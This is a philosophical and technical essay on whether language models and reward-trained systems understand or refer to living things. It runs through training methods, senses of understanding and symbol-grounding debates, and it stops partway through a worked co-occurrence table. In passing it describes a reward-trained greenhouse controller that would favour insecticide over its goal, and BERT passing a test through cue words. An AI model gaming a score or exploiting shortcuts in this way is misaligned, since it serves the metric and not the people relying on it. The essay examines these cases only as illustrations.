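# Whether predictive and optimising AI systems can understand the living world

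## What it would mean for a predictive system to understand the living world

AI systems now write about ecology, propose new proteins and forecast how cells will respond to a drug. Most learned to do this by predicting data, by choosing actions that raise a score, or by both. Neither method requires contact with an organism. Critics conclude that these systems handle abstractions cut off from the physical and biological dependencies behind the data. Defenders answer that, past a certain point, no system can predict or act well without a model of those dependencies.

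Much of this disagreement arises because people on both sides use the word "understand" to describe rather different achievements. It helps to know first what happens in training, and then what answering yes or no would mean.

### How the systems learn

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common procedure splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and adjusts that list layer by layer based on the surrounding text. It then assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

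In predictive training, developers run the network on real data and compare its probabilities with what in fact came next. They then change the parameters slightly, so that the actual continuation would have received a higher probability. The penalty that drives the change is a negative logarithm:

penalty = −log p(what occurred, given what came before)

Suppose the text reads "ladybirds eat aphids" and the network has processed the first two words. If it gave "aphids" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives no penalty. Averaged over a large body of text, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows each context. The penalty depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the words in the text, so a mistake about what ladybirds eat increases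 it only if the mistake lowers the probability of words that somebody wrote.

The same method also works on biological data. Researchers can hide one amino acid in a protein sequence, or the activity of one gene in a cell, and train a network to predict what is missing. A model trained once on a large body of such data and then reused for many tasks is called a foundation model.

Training towards a reward uses a score instead of a correct continuation. The system tries actions, each outcome is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. A greenhouse controller that earned a point for every aphid-free plant would come to favour whatever raised the count, whether that was releasing ladybirds or spraying insecticide. An optimising system is any system trained or built to choose actions in this way. After their predictive training, language models go through a version of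 this process in which human raters mark their answers and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers also train them to produce intermediate reasoning before they reply.

Both methods select for what worked in training. If the greenhouse controller is moved to an open field, where ladybirds can leave, what it learned may no longer work. This difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used is called distribution shift. Systems are especially vulnerable to it when they have learned a heuristic, a rule that gives right answers on familiar cases without representing what makes them right.

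### Representations and world models

Whether a network has anything better than heuristics depends on its internal states, which researchers loosely call "representations". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word. On the most permissive usage, any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, or to be in a format that other parts of the system can readily use. The retina's output, for example, contains the identity of an object in view, but the brain must process that output much further before it can use the information. The strictest usage requires the state to affect what the system does.

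For the question of understanding, it seems right to use "representation" in the strict sense, to mean an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses. Information that a network doesn't use explains none of its behaviour. Some philosophers, including Harding (2023), also require that a representation be able to misrepresent its object. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria but drops this requirement from its own test.

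A world model is an internal representation of the states of some domain and how they change. A world model of an epidemic would represent who is near whom and who can infect whom, so that the system could work out where the disease will spread next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a weak sense of the term from a strong one. In the weak sense, a network has a world model if an outside observer can decode the state of the domain from the network's activity. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, causally affect the output and support generalisation to new situations. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it has a world model, because they are applying different standards.

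### Ladybirds eat aphids

Almost any language model can produce the sentence "ladybirds eat aphids". We can ask at least four questions about a system that does so. Do its words refer to the insects? Does it get right which insect eats which, and how both relate to ants, wasps and bean plants? Does it know what would happen if a grower released ladybirds into an infested greenhouse? And does it understand what being eaten means for an aphid?

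Answering yes to any one of these questions doesn't settle the next, but people often treat them as a single question and mistake arguments about one for arguments about another.

A word can refer to something even when the speaker is wrong about how that thing relates to others. A gardener who thinks that ladybirds eat her roses is wrong about ladybirds, and she can only be wrong about them if her word already refers to them. Knowing the relations is not enough to establish reference either. Someone given a complete chart of who eats whom in a meadow, with code numbers in place of species names and no key, would have the whole pattern but no idea which animals it describes. What first connects a word to its object is disputed. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, points out that children pick out red things without any definition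 of "red", and holds that people learn the word's meaning through experience with red things. Well-known thought experiments about a man in a room of Chinese symbols and an octopus on an undersea cable raise the same worry about machines.

Knowing how species interact, such as that ladybirds eat aphids, is not enough to predict what releasing ladybirds in a greenhouse would do, or to decide how many to release. The beetles may fly out of the vents, ants may drive them off, or the aphids may breed faster than the beetles can eat them. Predicting the outcome requires knowledge of rates and conditions. It also requires knowledge of the effects of an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, as an experimenter does, instead of observing the value it happens to take.

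Even a large number of correct answers about who eats whom would not make the further knowledge overwhelmingly likely. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) shows why, using two systems that hold the same accurate map of six places and run the same route-finding procedure. They agree on every question about the map: which places connect, which are reachable, and which route is shortest. Both then receive reports on all fifteen possible connections in a different network. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old map and still uses it correctly. No test on the old network could have revealed this difference, because every such test exercises only the use of a map.

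Wu's subject is the difference between using a representation and being able to acquire one, but the same form of argument applies to ladybirds. Even a thousand questions about diet test only what a system has learned about diet. Wu also makes a point that critics of AI sometimes forget, which is that when one capacity doesn't entail another, this is not evidence that the second is missing. A system that has the relations right may also be able to predict what a release would do, but researchers need to test for that separately.

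Finally, a pest-control adviser might predict next week's aphid count to within a few per cent without having any view on what, if anything, is good or bad for the aphid itself. If aphids feel nothing, perhaps nothing is good or bad for them. But in another sense, which does not depend on feeling, something is at stake for an aphid, because being eaten ends the activity by which it keeps itself alive. Nothing is at stake in this way for a column in the adviser's spreadsheet. Philosophers and theoretical biologists seriously disagree about whether only a living thing can understand this.

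If understanding an event in an aphid's life required first-hand acquaintance with exactly that event, no human would understand it either. A critic who uses the lack of such acquaintance against machines therefore needs to say what people have that stands in for it, and why it is close enough. Hunger, injury and the prospect of dying are the obvious candidates.

### What people mean by "understanding"

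People have different criteria for what counts as understanding. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of past observations. EQUATION ignores air resistance and computes the distance d from d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, but people could still disagree about which program understands falling objects better.

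Anyone who equates understanding with reliable use will be drawn to LOOK-UP, at least until the test includes a time missing from the table. The view that understanding is reliable use is the working assumption behind most benchmarks, the standardised tests by which developers compare systems, and it has philosophical roots in Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), an early survey of the controversy, reports that researchers who credit language models with understanding base their case largely on such performance.

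The weakness of this approach is that a system can score well for the wrong reason. Mitchell and Krakauer's example is BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about short arguments. The researchers who obtained that result also found that words such as "not" in the answer options helped give away the correct one. When they altered the test to remove this clue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing. A defender of reliable use can respond by also requiring success under distribution shift, which BERT lacked. This is sensible, but the standard then depends on someone's judgement about which shifts should matter.

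Those who think understanding means having a causal or explanatory model prefer EQUATION. On this view, LOOK-UP lacks something even when its answers are perfect, because nothing inside it represents how distance depends on time. Mitchell and Krakauer lean towards this view. They describe human understanding as resting on concepts that include causal knowledge and let people reason about what would have happened otherwise. Cognitive scientists often use "understanding" in this sense, as do many researchers who study the internals of neural networks. The weakness of this view is that a system could have an internal model and not use it properly. A student whose brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but who constantly misapplied it, would hardly count as understanding gravity.

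Choosing this sense of understanding does not settle whether AI systems have it. Mitchell and Krakauer, writing about the models of 2022, judged that the relevant abilities were largely absent. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also requires an adequate internal model, one that tracks real regularities in its target and supports reliable prediction, and argues that current deep learning systems often have one. But he says they generally fall short of the scientific ideal, because their understanding is only weakly unifying and does not explicitly reduce the phenomenon to anything simpler. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding as having a structure-sensitive mental model that helps to predict and compress the data of a domain, and treats success in forecasting new data as the most direct evidence for such a model. Critics of predictive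 systems reject this inference from good forecasts to a grasp of what produces the data.

Understanding can also mean lived acquaintance, and those who think that a mind needs a body, or a life, use the word in this way. Mitchell and Krakauer report the argument that a language model can use the word "tickle" but has never had the sensation, and that understanding the word means connecting it with the sensation rather than with other words. This sense of understanding is somewhat plausible for grief or love, and perhaps hunger, but hardly so for falling objects. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted measure of subjective experience, which makes the requirement very hard to test. They also raise the possibility that experience matters only because a being cannot build the right internal model of love without it, in which case the understanding would consist in the model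 rather than the experience.

In the ladybird example, reliable use gets a system only as far as having the relations right. The greenhouse release calls for a causal model, and asking what things are like for the aphid raises the question of lived acquaintance. Reference does not correspond to any of these. Chen and colleagues treat it as a possible extra requirement about a system's history, namely that its states arose through a suitable connection with the things themselves.

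In everyday life people rarely need to separate these senses. A doctor who can explain a disease can usually also predict its course and say what would happen without treatment, so one sign of understanding is decent evidence for the others. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this inference becomes risky with language models. They take studies of the models' internal workings to suggest that many parallel mechanisms contribute to each answer, some of them sound procedures and others crude shortcuts. A model's skill at explaining may then have little to do with its skill at predicting.

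They also argue that the question matters in practice. Suppose a doctor consults a model about a puzzling patient and receives an unexpected diagnosis. Even if the model scores 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, she can't judge from that score whether to trust this answer, because she consulted the model about an unusual case. She needs to know whether the output depends on how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related, or on which medical phrases tend to occur together. She can avoid the word "understanding", but she will still end up drawing the same distinction. This argument seems right as far as it goes. It shows that the causal sense of understanding matters in practice, but leaves open whether lived acquaintance also matters in such cases.

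### A lasting split, and the systems it now concerns

Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked natural-language processing researchers whether some model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Given the different senses just described, it is hard to tell how much respondents disagreed about machines and how much they disagreed about what "non-trivial" means.

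Four years of far more capable models have not produced a consensus, and van Duijn and colleagues write in their 2026 textbook that the field "remains deeply divided" on this question. Queloz and Beckmann describe one camp that readily applies words like "understanding" to language models, another that accepts only statistical terms, and a third that does not care as long as the outputs are good. Keller and Eisenmann trace part of the sceptical case to two mistakes. The first is inferring that a model's internal processing must be simple because its training objective is simple. Evolution's "objectives" of survival and reproduction are equally simple, yet they gave rise to territorial defence and social bonds. The second is treating understanding as all or nothing, so that any failure a human would avoid proves that a model understands nothing. Correcting these mistakes removes two quick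 arguments that models cannot understand, but it does not show that any given model does.

The kind of system under discussion has changed a great deal. The 2022 survey asked about models trained only on text, and many of the classic arguments are about such models too. Text is now only part of a leading model's training. Many of the most powerful models also process images and audio, and some process video, by turning each into tokens. Developers train them further with rewards and connect them to tools, so that a model can run a program, search the web or operate a browser and receive the result. The foundation models that biologists use may involve no ordinary text, only sequences and laboratory measurements.

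van Duijn and colleagues think that images, tools and action weaken the premise of arguments about systems with nothing but text. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it has received some feedback from the world about the word "delete". They add some reservations. The feedback mostly arrives as more text, and it alters the model's parameters only if developers use the record of the episode for further training. Nothing physical is at stake for the model either, since no action of its own can hurt it. And whether acting on the world changes a model's internal representations at all is something that, as far as they know, nobody has yet tested.

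It also matters which system a claim is about. Chen and colleagues distinguish between a general type of model, a particular trained model, a trained model equipped with tools, and an arrangement of models, tools and people. A language model that gives poor advice about releasing ladybirds might do much better with access to a population simulator. The credit for the better answer would then belong to the combination, and the improvement would not show whether the language model itself had learned anything new about ladybirds.

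## How words and internal states could refer to things in the world

A gardener learns the word "ladybird" while looking at ladybirds, whereas a language model has processed the word many thousands of times without ever encountering the insect. Could the model's word still be about ladybirds, and could anything inside the model be about them, whether or not anyone reads its output? Philosophers argued over versions of these questions long before language models existed, and most of the recent arguments are responses to the old ones.

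### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to work out which symbols to pass back, identifying each symbol only by its shape. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. Searle claimed that he would still understand no Chinese, even though he would be doing everything a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

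One well-known reply is that the man is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. It isn't obvious that Searle's answer works, because people can't report much of what goes on in their heads, and the memorised program might understand Chinese without the man being able to tell.

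Another reply was to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols, and he would not know that they came from a camera. This is true, but it concerns only what the man knows. Some of the symbols would now depend systematically on what was in front of the robot. Perhaps that would be enough for the symbols to be about those things, even if nobody in the room understood them.

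### Harnad's dictionary, and his way out of it

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad separated these two issues in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how the symbols inside a system could have a meaning of their own, instead of one that human readers supply. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that this question is narrower than Searle's. Harnad left understanding aside and addressed only programs that manipulate discrete symbols by explicit rules. He also thought the problem could be solved.

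Harnad's example was a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word she looks up is defined by other Chinese words, which she then has to look up too. Because the dictionary is finite, she eventually returns to words she has already seen, without ever getting from a symbol to a thing. Codebreakers do sometimes decipher unknown scripts, but Harnad noted that they already have a first language and know a good deal about the world, while someone learning Chinese from the dictionary as a first language would have neither advantage.

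Harnad's solution was to build some symbols up from the senses. A horse in view projects a pattern onto the retina, and the system keeps an internal copy that preserves something of the pattern's shape, which Harnad called an iconic representation. This copy lets the system judge whether two views are alike, but not what they are views of. To identify a horse, the system must learn from trial and correction which features horses share and other things lack, and discard the rest. The result is a categorical representation, in effect a detector for horses, and the name "horse" attaches to it. Harnad thought neural networks were good candidates for learning such detectors.

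Once some names are grounded in this way, the system can learn others through language. If it has also learned "stripes" from examples and is then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it should be able to pick out a zebra the first time it sees one. The new word is grounded through the words used to define it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking the word "horse" to a horse detector only connects two internal states. We still need to know what makes the detector's activity about horses. Harnad's later blog post responding to their paper, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), suggests an answer. He counts a word as directly grounded for someone who can recognise and manipulate the things it names. On this view, grounding depends on what a system can do with actual horses rather than on which internal states it connects, so a system with no senses or limbs has no directly grounded words.

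### How many words need a footing outside language

Learning every word by handling its referent would be hard, but nobody has to, because people can learn many words from definitions. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Massé, Lopes and colleagues, including Harnad, worked out how few words need to be learned directly. They treated a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. They removed the many words that define no others, then the words that had defined only those, and so on until no more could be removed. About a tenth of the dictionary remained.

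Many of the remaining definitions are circular. If a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big", someone who knows neither word can't learn them from these definitions, but someone who learns one by other means can then work out the other. The task is therefore to find the smallest set of words that breaks every circle. This set was about 1% of the dictionary, or around 1,000 words according to Harnad. Each dictionary has a huge number of such sets, so no single list is privileged.

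This result is about definitions, and real definitions are approximate. A person who learned "ladybird" as "small round beetle, red with black spots" would fail to recognise the yellow ones. The network also doesn't show that the starting words can only come from the senses. Still, the result makes the regress look less hopeless, because a learner needs to get perhaps a thousand words by some means other than definitions, and can in principle learn the rest from definitions.

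### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller applied this worry to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it gets very good at predicting how each castaway will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of them itself, posing as the other.

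Small talk goes well. But the castaway invents a coconut catapult and asks her friend to build one too and report back, and later she is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail, since it has no idea what "coconut" or "stick" picks out. We can set out the argument behind the story as follows:

1. A language model's training data contain only linguistic form, meaning the observable marks or sounds.
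2. Meaning is a relation between form and something that is not form, namely what speakers intend to convey, which is often about the world.
3. A learner that has only the form cannot work out what stands at the other end of the relation.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller meant this argument to apply only to training on form alone, and they allowed that other kinds of data could make a difference. It therefore applies only partly to many of today's leading models, which also learn from images and from feedback. For a text-only model, the conclusion follows from the premises, so whether it holds depends on whether the third premise is true.

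Data about one kind of thing can carry information about another. The widths of tree rings, for example, record wet and dry years. A critic can answer that researchers read rainfall from the rings only because they already know about rain, which was also Harnad's point about codebreakers. That seems a fair answer, but it changes the claim. Form does carry information about what shaped it, and the open question is how much of that information a learner with no prior knowledge can recover. Experiments on colour, space and sensory judgements can measure how much structure text holds, but there is fairly wide agreement that structure alone would not settle what the words refer to.

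The phrase "learn meaning" is also ambiguous. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but the signals it sends could still be about coconuts. A child who tells her mother that the hospital rang about the biopsy has passed on a message about a biopsy, even if she doesn't know what one is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible answers to the kind of question that was supposed to expose the octopus. They therefore retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. Many people will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing, but in this version they can no longer cite its behaviour as evidence.

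### Meaning from roles

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that reference is less central to meaning than the octopus story suggests. They hold that important parts of meaning consist in conceptual role, which is how an internal state relates to the states that lead to it, follow from it or resemble it. Words like "phlogiston" make this view appealing. Phlogiston never existed, so the word has nothing to refer to, but students can still learn what it meant, mainly by learning how chemists once connected it with burning, rusting and air.

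If meaning is largely a matter of role, text is a sensible place to look for it, because text records how people connect their ideas. Whether a model has learned the right roles then depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so knowing that it trained on text isn't enough to tell.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something like this for logical words. The meaning of "and" consists entirely of the inferences it allows, so a model that has learned those inferences may have learned the whole meaning. "Ladybird" is harder because, as with the meadow chart that came without a key, a state's role in the pattern doesn't settle which animal it stands for. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that human conceptual roles themselves rest on sensorimotor experience and social practice, and that a model learns only a shadow of those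 roles from text.

Piantadosi and Hill claim that a good deal of meaning doesn't need reference, not that conceptual roles provide it, so this isn't a serious objection to their view. To some extent, the two sides are defending different parts of what people ordinarily call meaning. The part that matters here is reference, which conceptual role leaves out.

### Reference from other speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam, one of its founders, said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. Saul Kripke made a similar case for names. Someone names a person, others learn the name from earlier speakers, and a speaker late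 in this chain can refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them.

On this view, whether a string of words refers to anything depends partly on where it came from. If an ant crawling over sand happened to trace the word "elm", the mark would refer to nothing. A language model's output differs because the model produces "elm" as a result of training on text that people wrote to talk about elms. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that such a history may be enough for a model's words to refer. If so, the model's word "elm" could refer to elms even if the model had very little information about them or had never seen one.

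The most obvious objection is that a model does not belong to the chain of speakers. Kripke required that a speaker who picks up a name intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. If I hear of Napoleon and give the name to my pet aardvark, I have broken the chain. It is unclear whether language models have any intentions. One could argue that training can replace the intention, since it pushes the model towards using each word as the community does. But then training, not intention, preserves the reference, and anyone who makes this argument has to explain why that is enough.

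Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is also about public words. An entry in a printed encyclopaedia refers to elms, even though the book doesn't use anything inside it to represent elms. So even if they are right, it remains an open question whether any of a model's internal states are about the things it discusses.

### Two conditions for an internal state to refer

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. Four of them connect a word to sensory and motor states, to other words, to a store of facts, or to what a conversation partner takes it to mean. They argue that these four can't solve Harnad's grounding problem, because each links one representation to another without explaining how the second came to be about anything. The fifth, referential grounding, connects a word to the thing itself, and they think Harnad's problem is really about this kind.

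To show the difference, they imagine an implant that records everything people see, hear and do from birth. Engineers train a network on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. In this network, the word "ladybird" would be connected to many sights, sounds and movements. Yet the network, like a language model, would have learned only from records of people's lives. If learning from records cuts a language model off from the world, it cuts this network off too. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but that is a difference of degree.

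According to the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), for an internal state to refer to something in the world, it must have the right causal-informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. This idea comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by its function.

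The first condition requires a correlation that has a cause, like the one between smoke and fire. A language model's states correlate with ladybirds only through a long chain, in which people saw ladybirds and wrote about them, and the model trained on the writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that many human thoughts depend on chains like this. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

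A representation can be wrong, so it must do more than correlate with what it represents. Smoke correlates with fire but can't be wrong about it. The second condition is meant to explain how a representation can be wrong. For example, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution favoured animals whose cells responded to them. A cell that fires when there is no edge has failed at that function and misrepresented the scene. Similarly, a state in a language model could be wrong about ladybirds only if something in its history had given it the function of indicating them.

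Predicting the next word doesn't obviously give a model's internal states the job of tracking the world, since a model succeeds at it by matching text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that it might do so in narrow domains such as board games. Their main argument is about fine-tuning, the later stage of training that uses human ratings. Developers ask the raters to favour answers that are true as well as helpful and harmless, and whether an answer is true depends on how the world is.

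### A worked example: fine-tuning and ladybird larvae

Suppose that gardeners write to a model about larvae on their bean plants. Half of them describe ladybird larvae, which eat aphids. The other half describe the larvae of a beetle that eats the beans. The model answers either "leave them" or "remove them". Somewhere in the network there is a state s, which is on (1) or off (0), and a connection of strength w through which s can affect the answer. The probability p of "leave them" is

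p = σ(b + ws)

where b is a fixed number and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start w is 0, so s makes no difference, and let us say that p is 0.4.

Raters who know their insects give a true answer a reward of 1 and a false answer 0. In practice raters usually compare several answers, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences, but the principle is the same. The expected reward is p when the insects are ladybird larvae and 1 − p when they are pests. Training moves w in whichever direction raises the expected reward. The slope with respect to w is p(1 − p)s, or 0.24s, in the ladybird cases, and −0.24s in the pest cases. Averaging over the two halves gives

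push on w = 0.24 × ½ × (share of ladybird cases with s on − share of pest cases with s on)

If s is on in 90% of the ladybird cases and 10% of the pest cases, the push is about 0.1, which strengthens the connection. If s is on in half of the cases of each kind, the push is zero. So s gains influence over the answer because it carries information about which insect is on the plant.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this kind of history gives a state a function. Suppose a gardener later describes a pest in a way that turns s on, and the model tells her to leave it alone. The model has misrepresented the pest as a ladybird larva, not merely produced an improbable word.

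In the example, s already existed after predictive training, and fine-tuning only gave it a use. A strict reader could dispute whether that counts as selecting s.

The other is that the result depends on the raters. Suppose they wrongly believed that all larvae are pests and always rewarded "remove them". The push on w would then be −0.12, and it would depend only on how often s is on, not on which insect turns it on. Training favours whatever the raters approve of, and their approval tracks ladybirds only because they, or the people they learned from, have dealt with ladybirds. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state may have a function and still perform it badly, as happens when prey animals constantly react to predators that aren't there. But if the raters' opinions had never depended on the insects, the state would not have that function.

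Another objection is that the two conditions are too easy to meet. When Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their view in a 2026 blog post, one commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of any ordinary industrial controller to make it behave successfully. This raises the question of whether the controller's states are also about the world. Defenders of teleosemantic theories may accept that they are, since these theories already apply to some very simple systems, including bacteria that navigate by magnetism. Coelho Mollo and Millière also insist that having states with content doesn't amount to having understanding or a mind. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but also much weaker than the claim that language models know what they are talking about.

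### Whether the grounding is borrowed

Floridi and his co-authors accept that a model's internal states may track features of the world. They deny that this solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem, and say that the model gets around it by using text that people have already grounded.

They set this out by comparing two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, she prompts a model and interprets its output. Call the two resulting sets P_human and P_AI. The model's answer is sound when

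P_AI ⊆ P_human

that is, when everything the model's output claims is also something that a well-informed person would get from the texts. Their example is a question about what photosynthesis needs. The human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. A model that answers "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound, whereas "light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails, because soil isn't in the set. People also have a direct route from experience to the world, and the diagram gives the model no such route.

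The diagram shows the position clearly but can't support it, because Floridi and colleagues chose where to draw the arrows. They also hold that models lack grounding and so are bound to give false answers. But people who have handled many plants also make false claims about them, and on this account a model that never strayed outside the human set would still be ungrounded. Error rates are therefore weak evidence about whether a system's states refer.

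Adding images or robots doesn't change their verdict. They say that a photograph is something people made with a camera, and that a robot processes digital representations of sensor data and lacks the experiential access that people have. But a person's brain also receives signals, as nerve impulses from the eye and the skin. If processing signals rules out contact with the world, it rules it out for people too. Their argument then depends on the claim that robots lack experience, which is a different requirement from reference.

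In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a December 2025 reply to Floridi and colleagues, Harnad agreed that models lack grounding but thought Floridi and colleagues' account of grounding was too thin. He stressed action over merely receiving input. On his account, a system grounds a word by learning, through trial, error and correction, to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. Conversation alone can't demonstrate this. To pass the test Harnad wants, a robot must be as hard to tell from a person in how it deals with objects as in how it talks.

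Harnad also has an answer to the uranium example. People learn most words from other words, but they can do this only because they have already grounded a base of words for themselves. A blind person learns about colour from what sighted people say, and connects it to direct experience of other kinds. A language model has no such base, so on Harnad's view it can't ground words even second-hand, and he calls its fluent performance "cheating". The model can still help someone else learn a word. A child who has grounded "beetle", "red" and "spot" could learn "ladybird" from a chatbot, because only the learner needs grounding.

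Both sides agree that reference can pass from one speaker to another, and that a model's links to the world all run through people. Their main disagreement seems to be whether a speaker must already have some reference of its own before it can inherit more. Human examples can't settle this, because every human speaker has some that isn't inherited. Putnam couldn't recognise an elm, for instance, but he could recognise a tree. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the models' complete dependence on human intermediaries a substantial difference from the biological case, but they don't think it prevents reference.

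Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, challenges the selection condition instead. The standard example in teleosemantics is a frog that snaps at flies. Frogs whose visual cells responded to the wrong things went hungry, so selection depended directly on the frogs' own contact with the world, and the animal that represented the fly was also the one that needed to eat it. With a language model, the raters have the contact with the world, and the model receives a score for how much they liked a piece of text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history is connected to the world through the raters. This fits the larva example, where the whole result depended on what the raters knew.

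It is less clear that borrowing makes the connection unreal. A photograph of a cat preserves the cat's shape and was caused by the cat, yet Cojocariu says it doesn't refer to the cat. An AI-generated picture may look exactly the same even though no cat was photographed, and he compares language models to the generated picture. But many people would say that the photograph is of that cat, and not of a similar one, because that cat caused it. A generated picture shows no particular cat, but this matters little for words like "cat" or "ladybird", which need a link to a whole kind. Actual cats did shape the data that such systems train on.

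In his other example, settlers take a language model to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because going outside can now kill them, but the model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air. This shows that the model's states don't keep up with its surroundings. But if the model is out of date, it is wrong about the outdoors, and it can only be wrong about the outdoors if it already represents them.

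Cojocariu's case also relies on the judgement passing through text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's own movements and records of what it did. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot achieve a particular result, such as putting a cup on a shelf. This wouldn't satisfy Cojocariu, who thinks grounding has to grow out of a series of encounters that matter to the organism having them. Whether anything can matter in this way to something that isn't alive is a separate dispute.

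### Grounding without a body

If grounding requires the right history, giving a system a body does not guarantee that its words refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, in which a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot carries out. The developers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's contact with apples did not help the model's states refer to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with an agent in a virtual room that looked at unfamiliar objects, received a name for each, such as "dax", and earned rewards for picking up the right one. They have little doubt that the agent's names refer, at least to objects in the virtual room.

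Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend a broader claim of this kind in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causality and learns from experience. They take grounding to mean that symbols have consistent values tied to something outside the symbols, and embodiment to mean presence in physical space. They argue that prediction needs neither, and offer language models as proof. They think the other three need grounding. An agent can't prefer one state to another unless something outside its symbols makes one better, and it learns about causes by acting and observing the result. But they argue that a digital environment with stable rules can provide all of this.

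Their example is an agent that runs on a server, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money online. Its human helper only follows instructions. The agent might sell code, compare how much each line of work earns and shift its effort accordingly.

If the four properties are sufficient for intelligence, and an agent without a body could have all of them, then intelligence doesn't require a body. Showing that grounding is *necessary* takes a further argument, because there might be a way to be intelligent without these four properties. Ma and Narayanan try to provide that argument by surveying five established definitions of intelligence and arguing that prediction alone satisfies none of them, so their case depends on how good those definitions are.

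They don't take a side on whether text alone can ground meaning, and they concede that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire an intuition for physical things. Their argument also leaves open what an agent's symbols are grounded in. The agent on the server gets feedback from files, payments and web pages, so its states could come to be about those. If it also wrote advice for gardeners, and was paid whether or not the aphids went away, nothing in that feedback would connect its word "ladybird" to the beetle.

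## What text reveals about things a model has never perceived

Even if a language model's word "ladybird" refers to the beetle, the model may know very little about ladybirds. If it trained only on text, it can have learned no more about them than people's writing contains. That is still a lot, because what people know about a thing affects which words they use around its name. According to the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

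Suppose we count how often three words share a sentence with "hunts", "garden" and "petals" in a small collection of nature writing. These counts are invented:

| | hunts | garden | petals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ladybird | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| lacewing | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is a crude embedding. To compare two rows, we can multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of their lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 5 for every row here.

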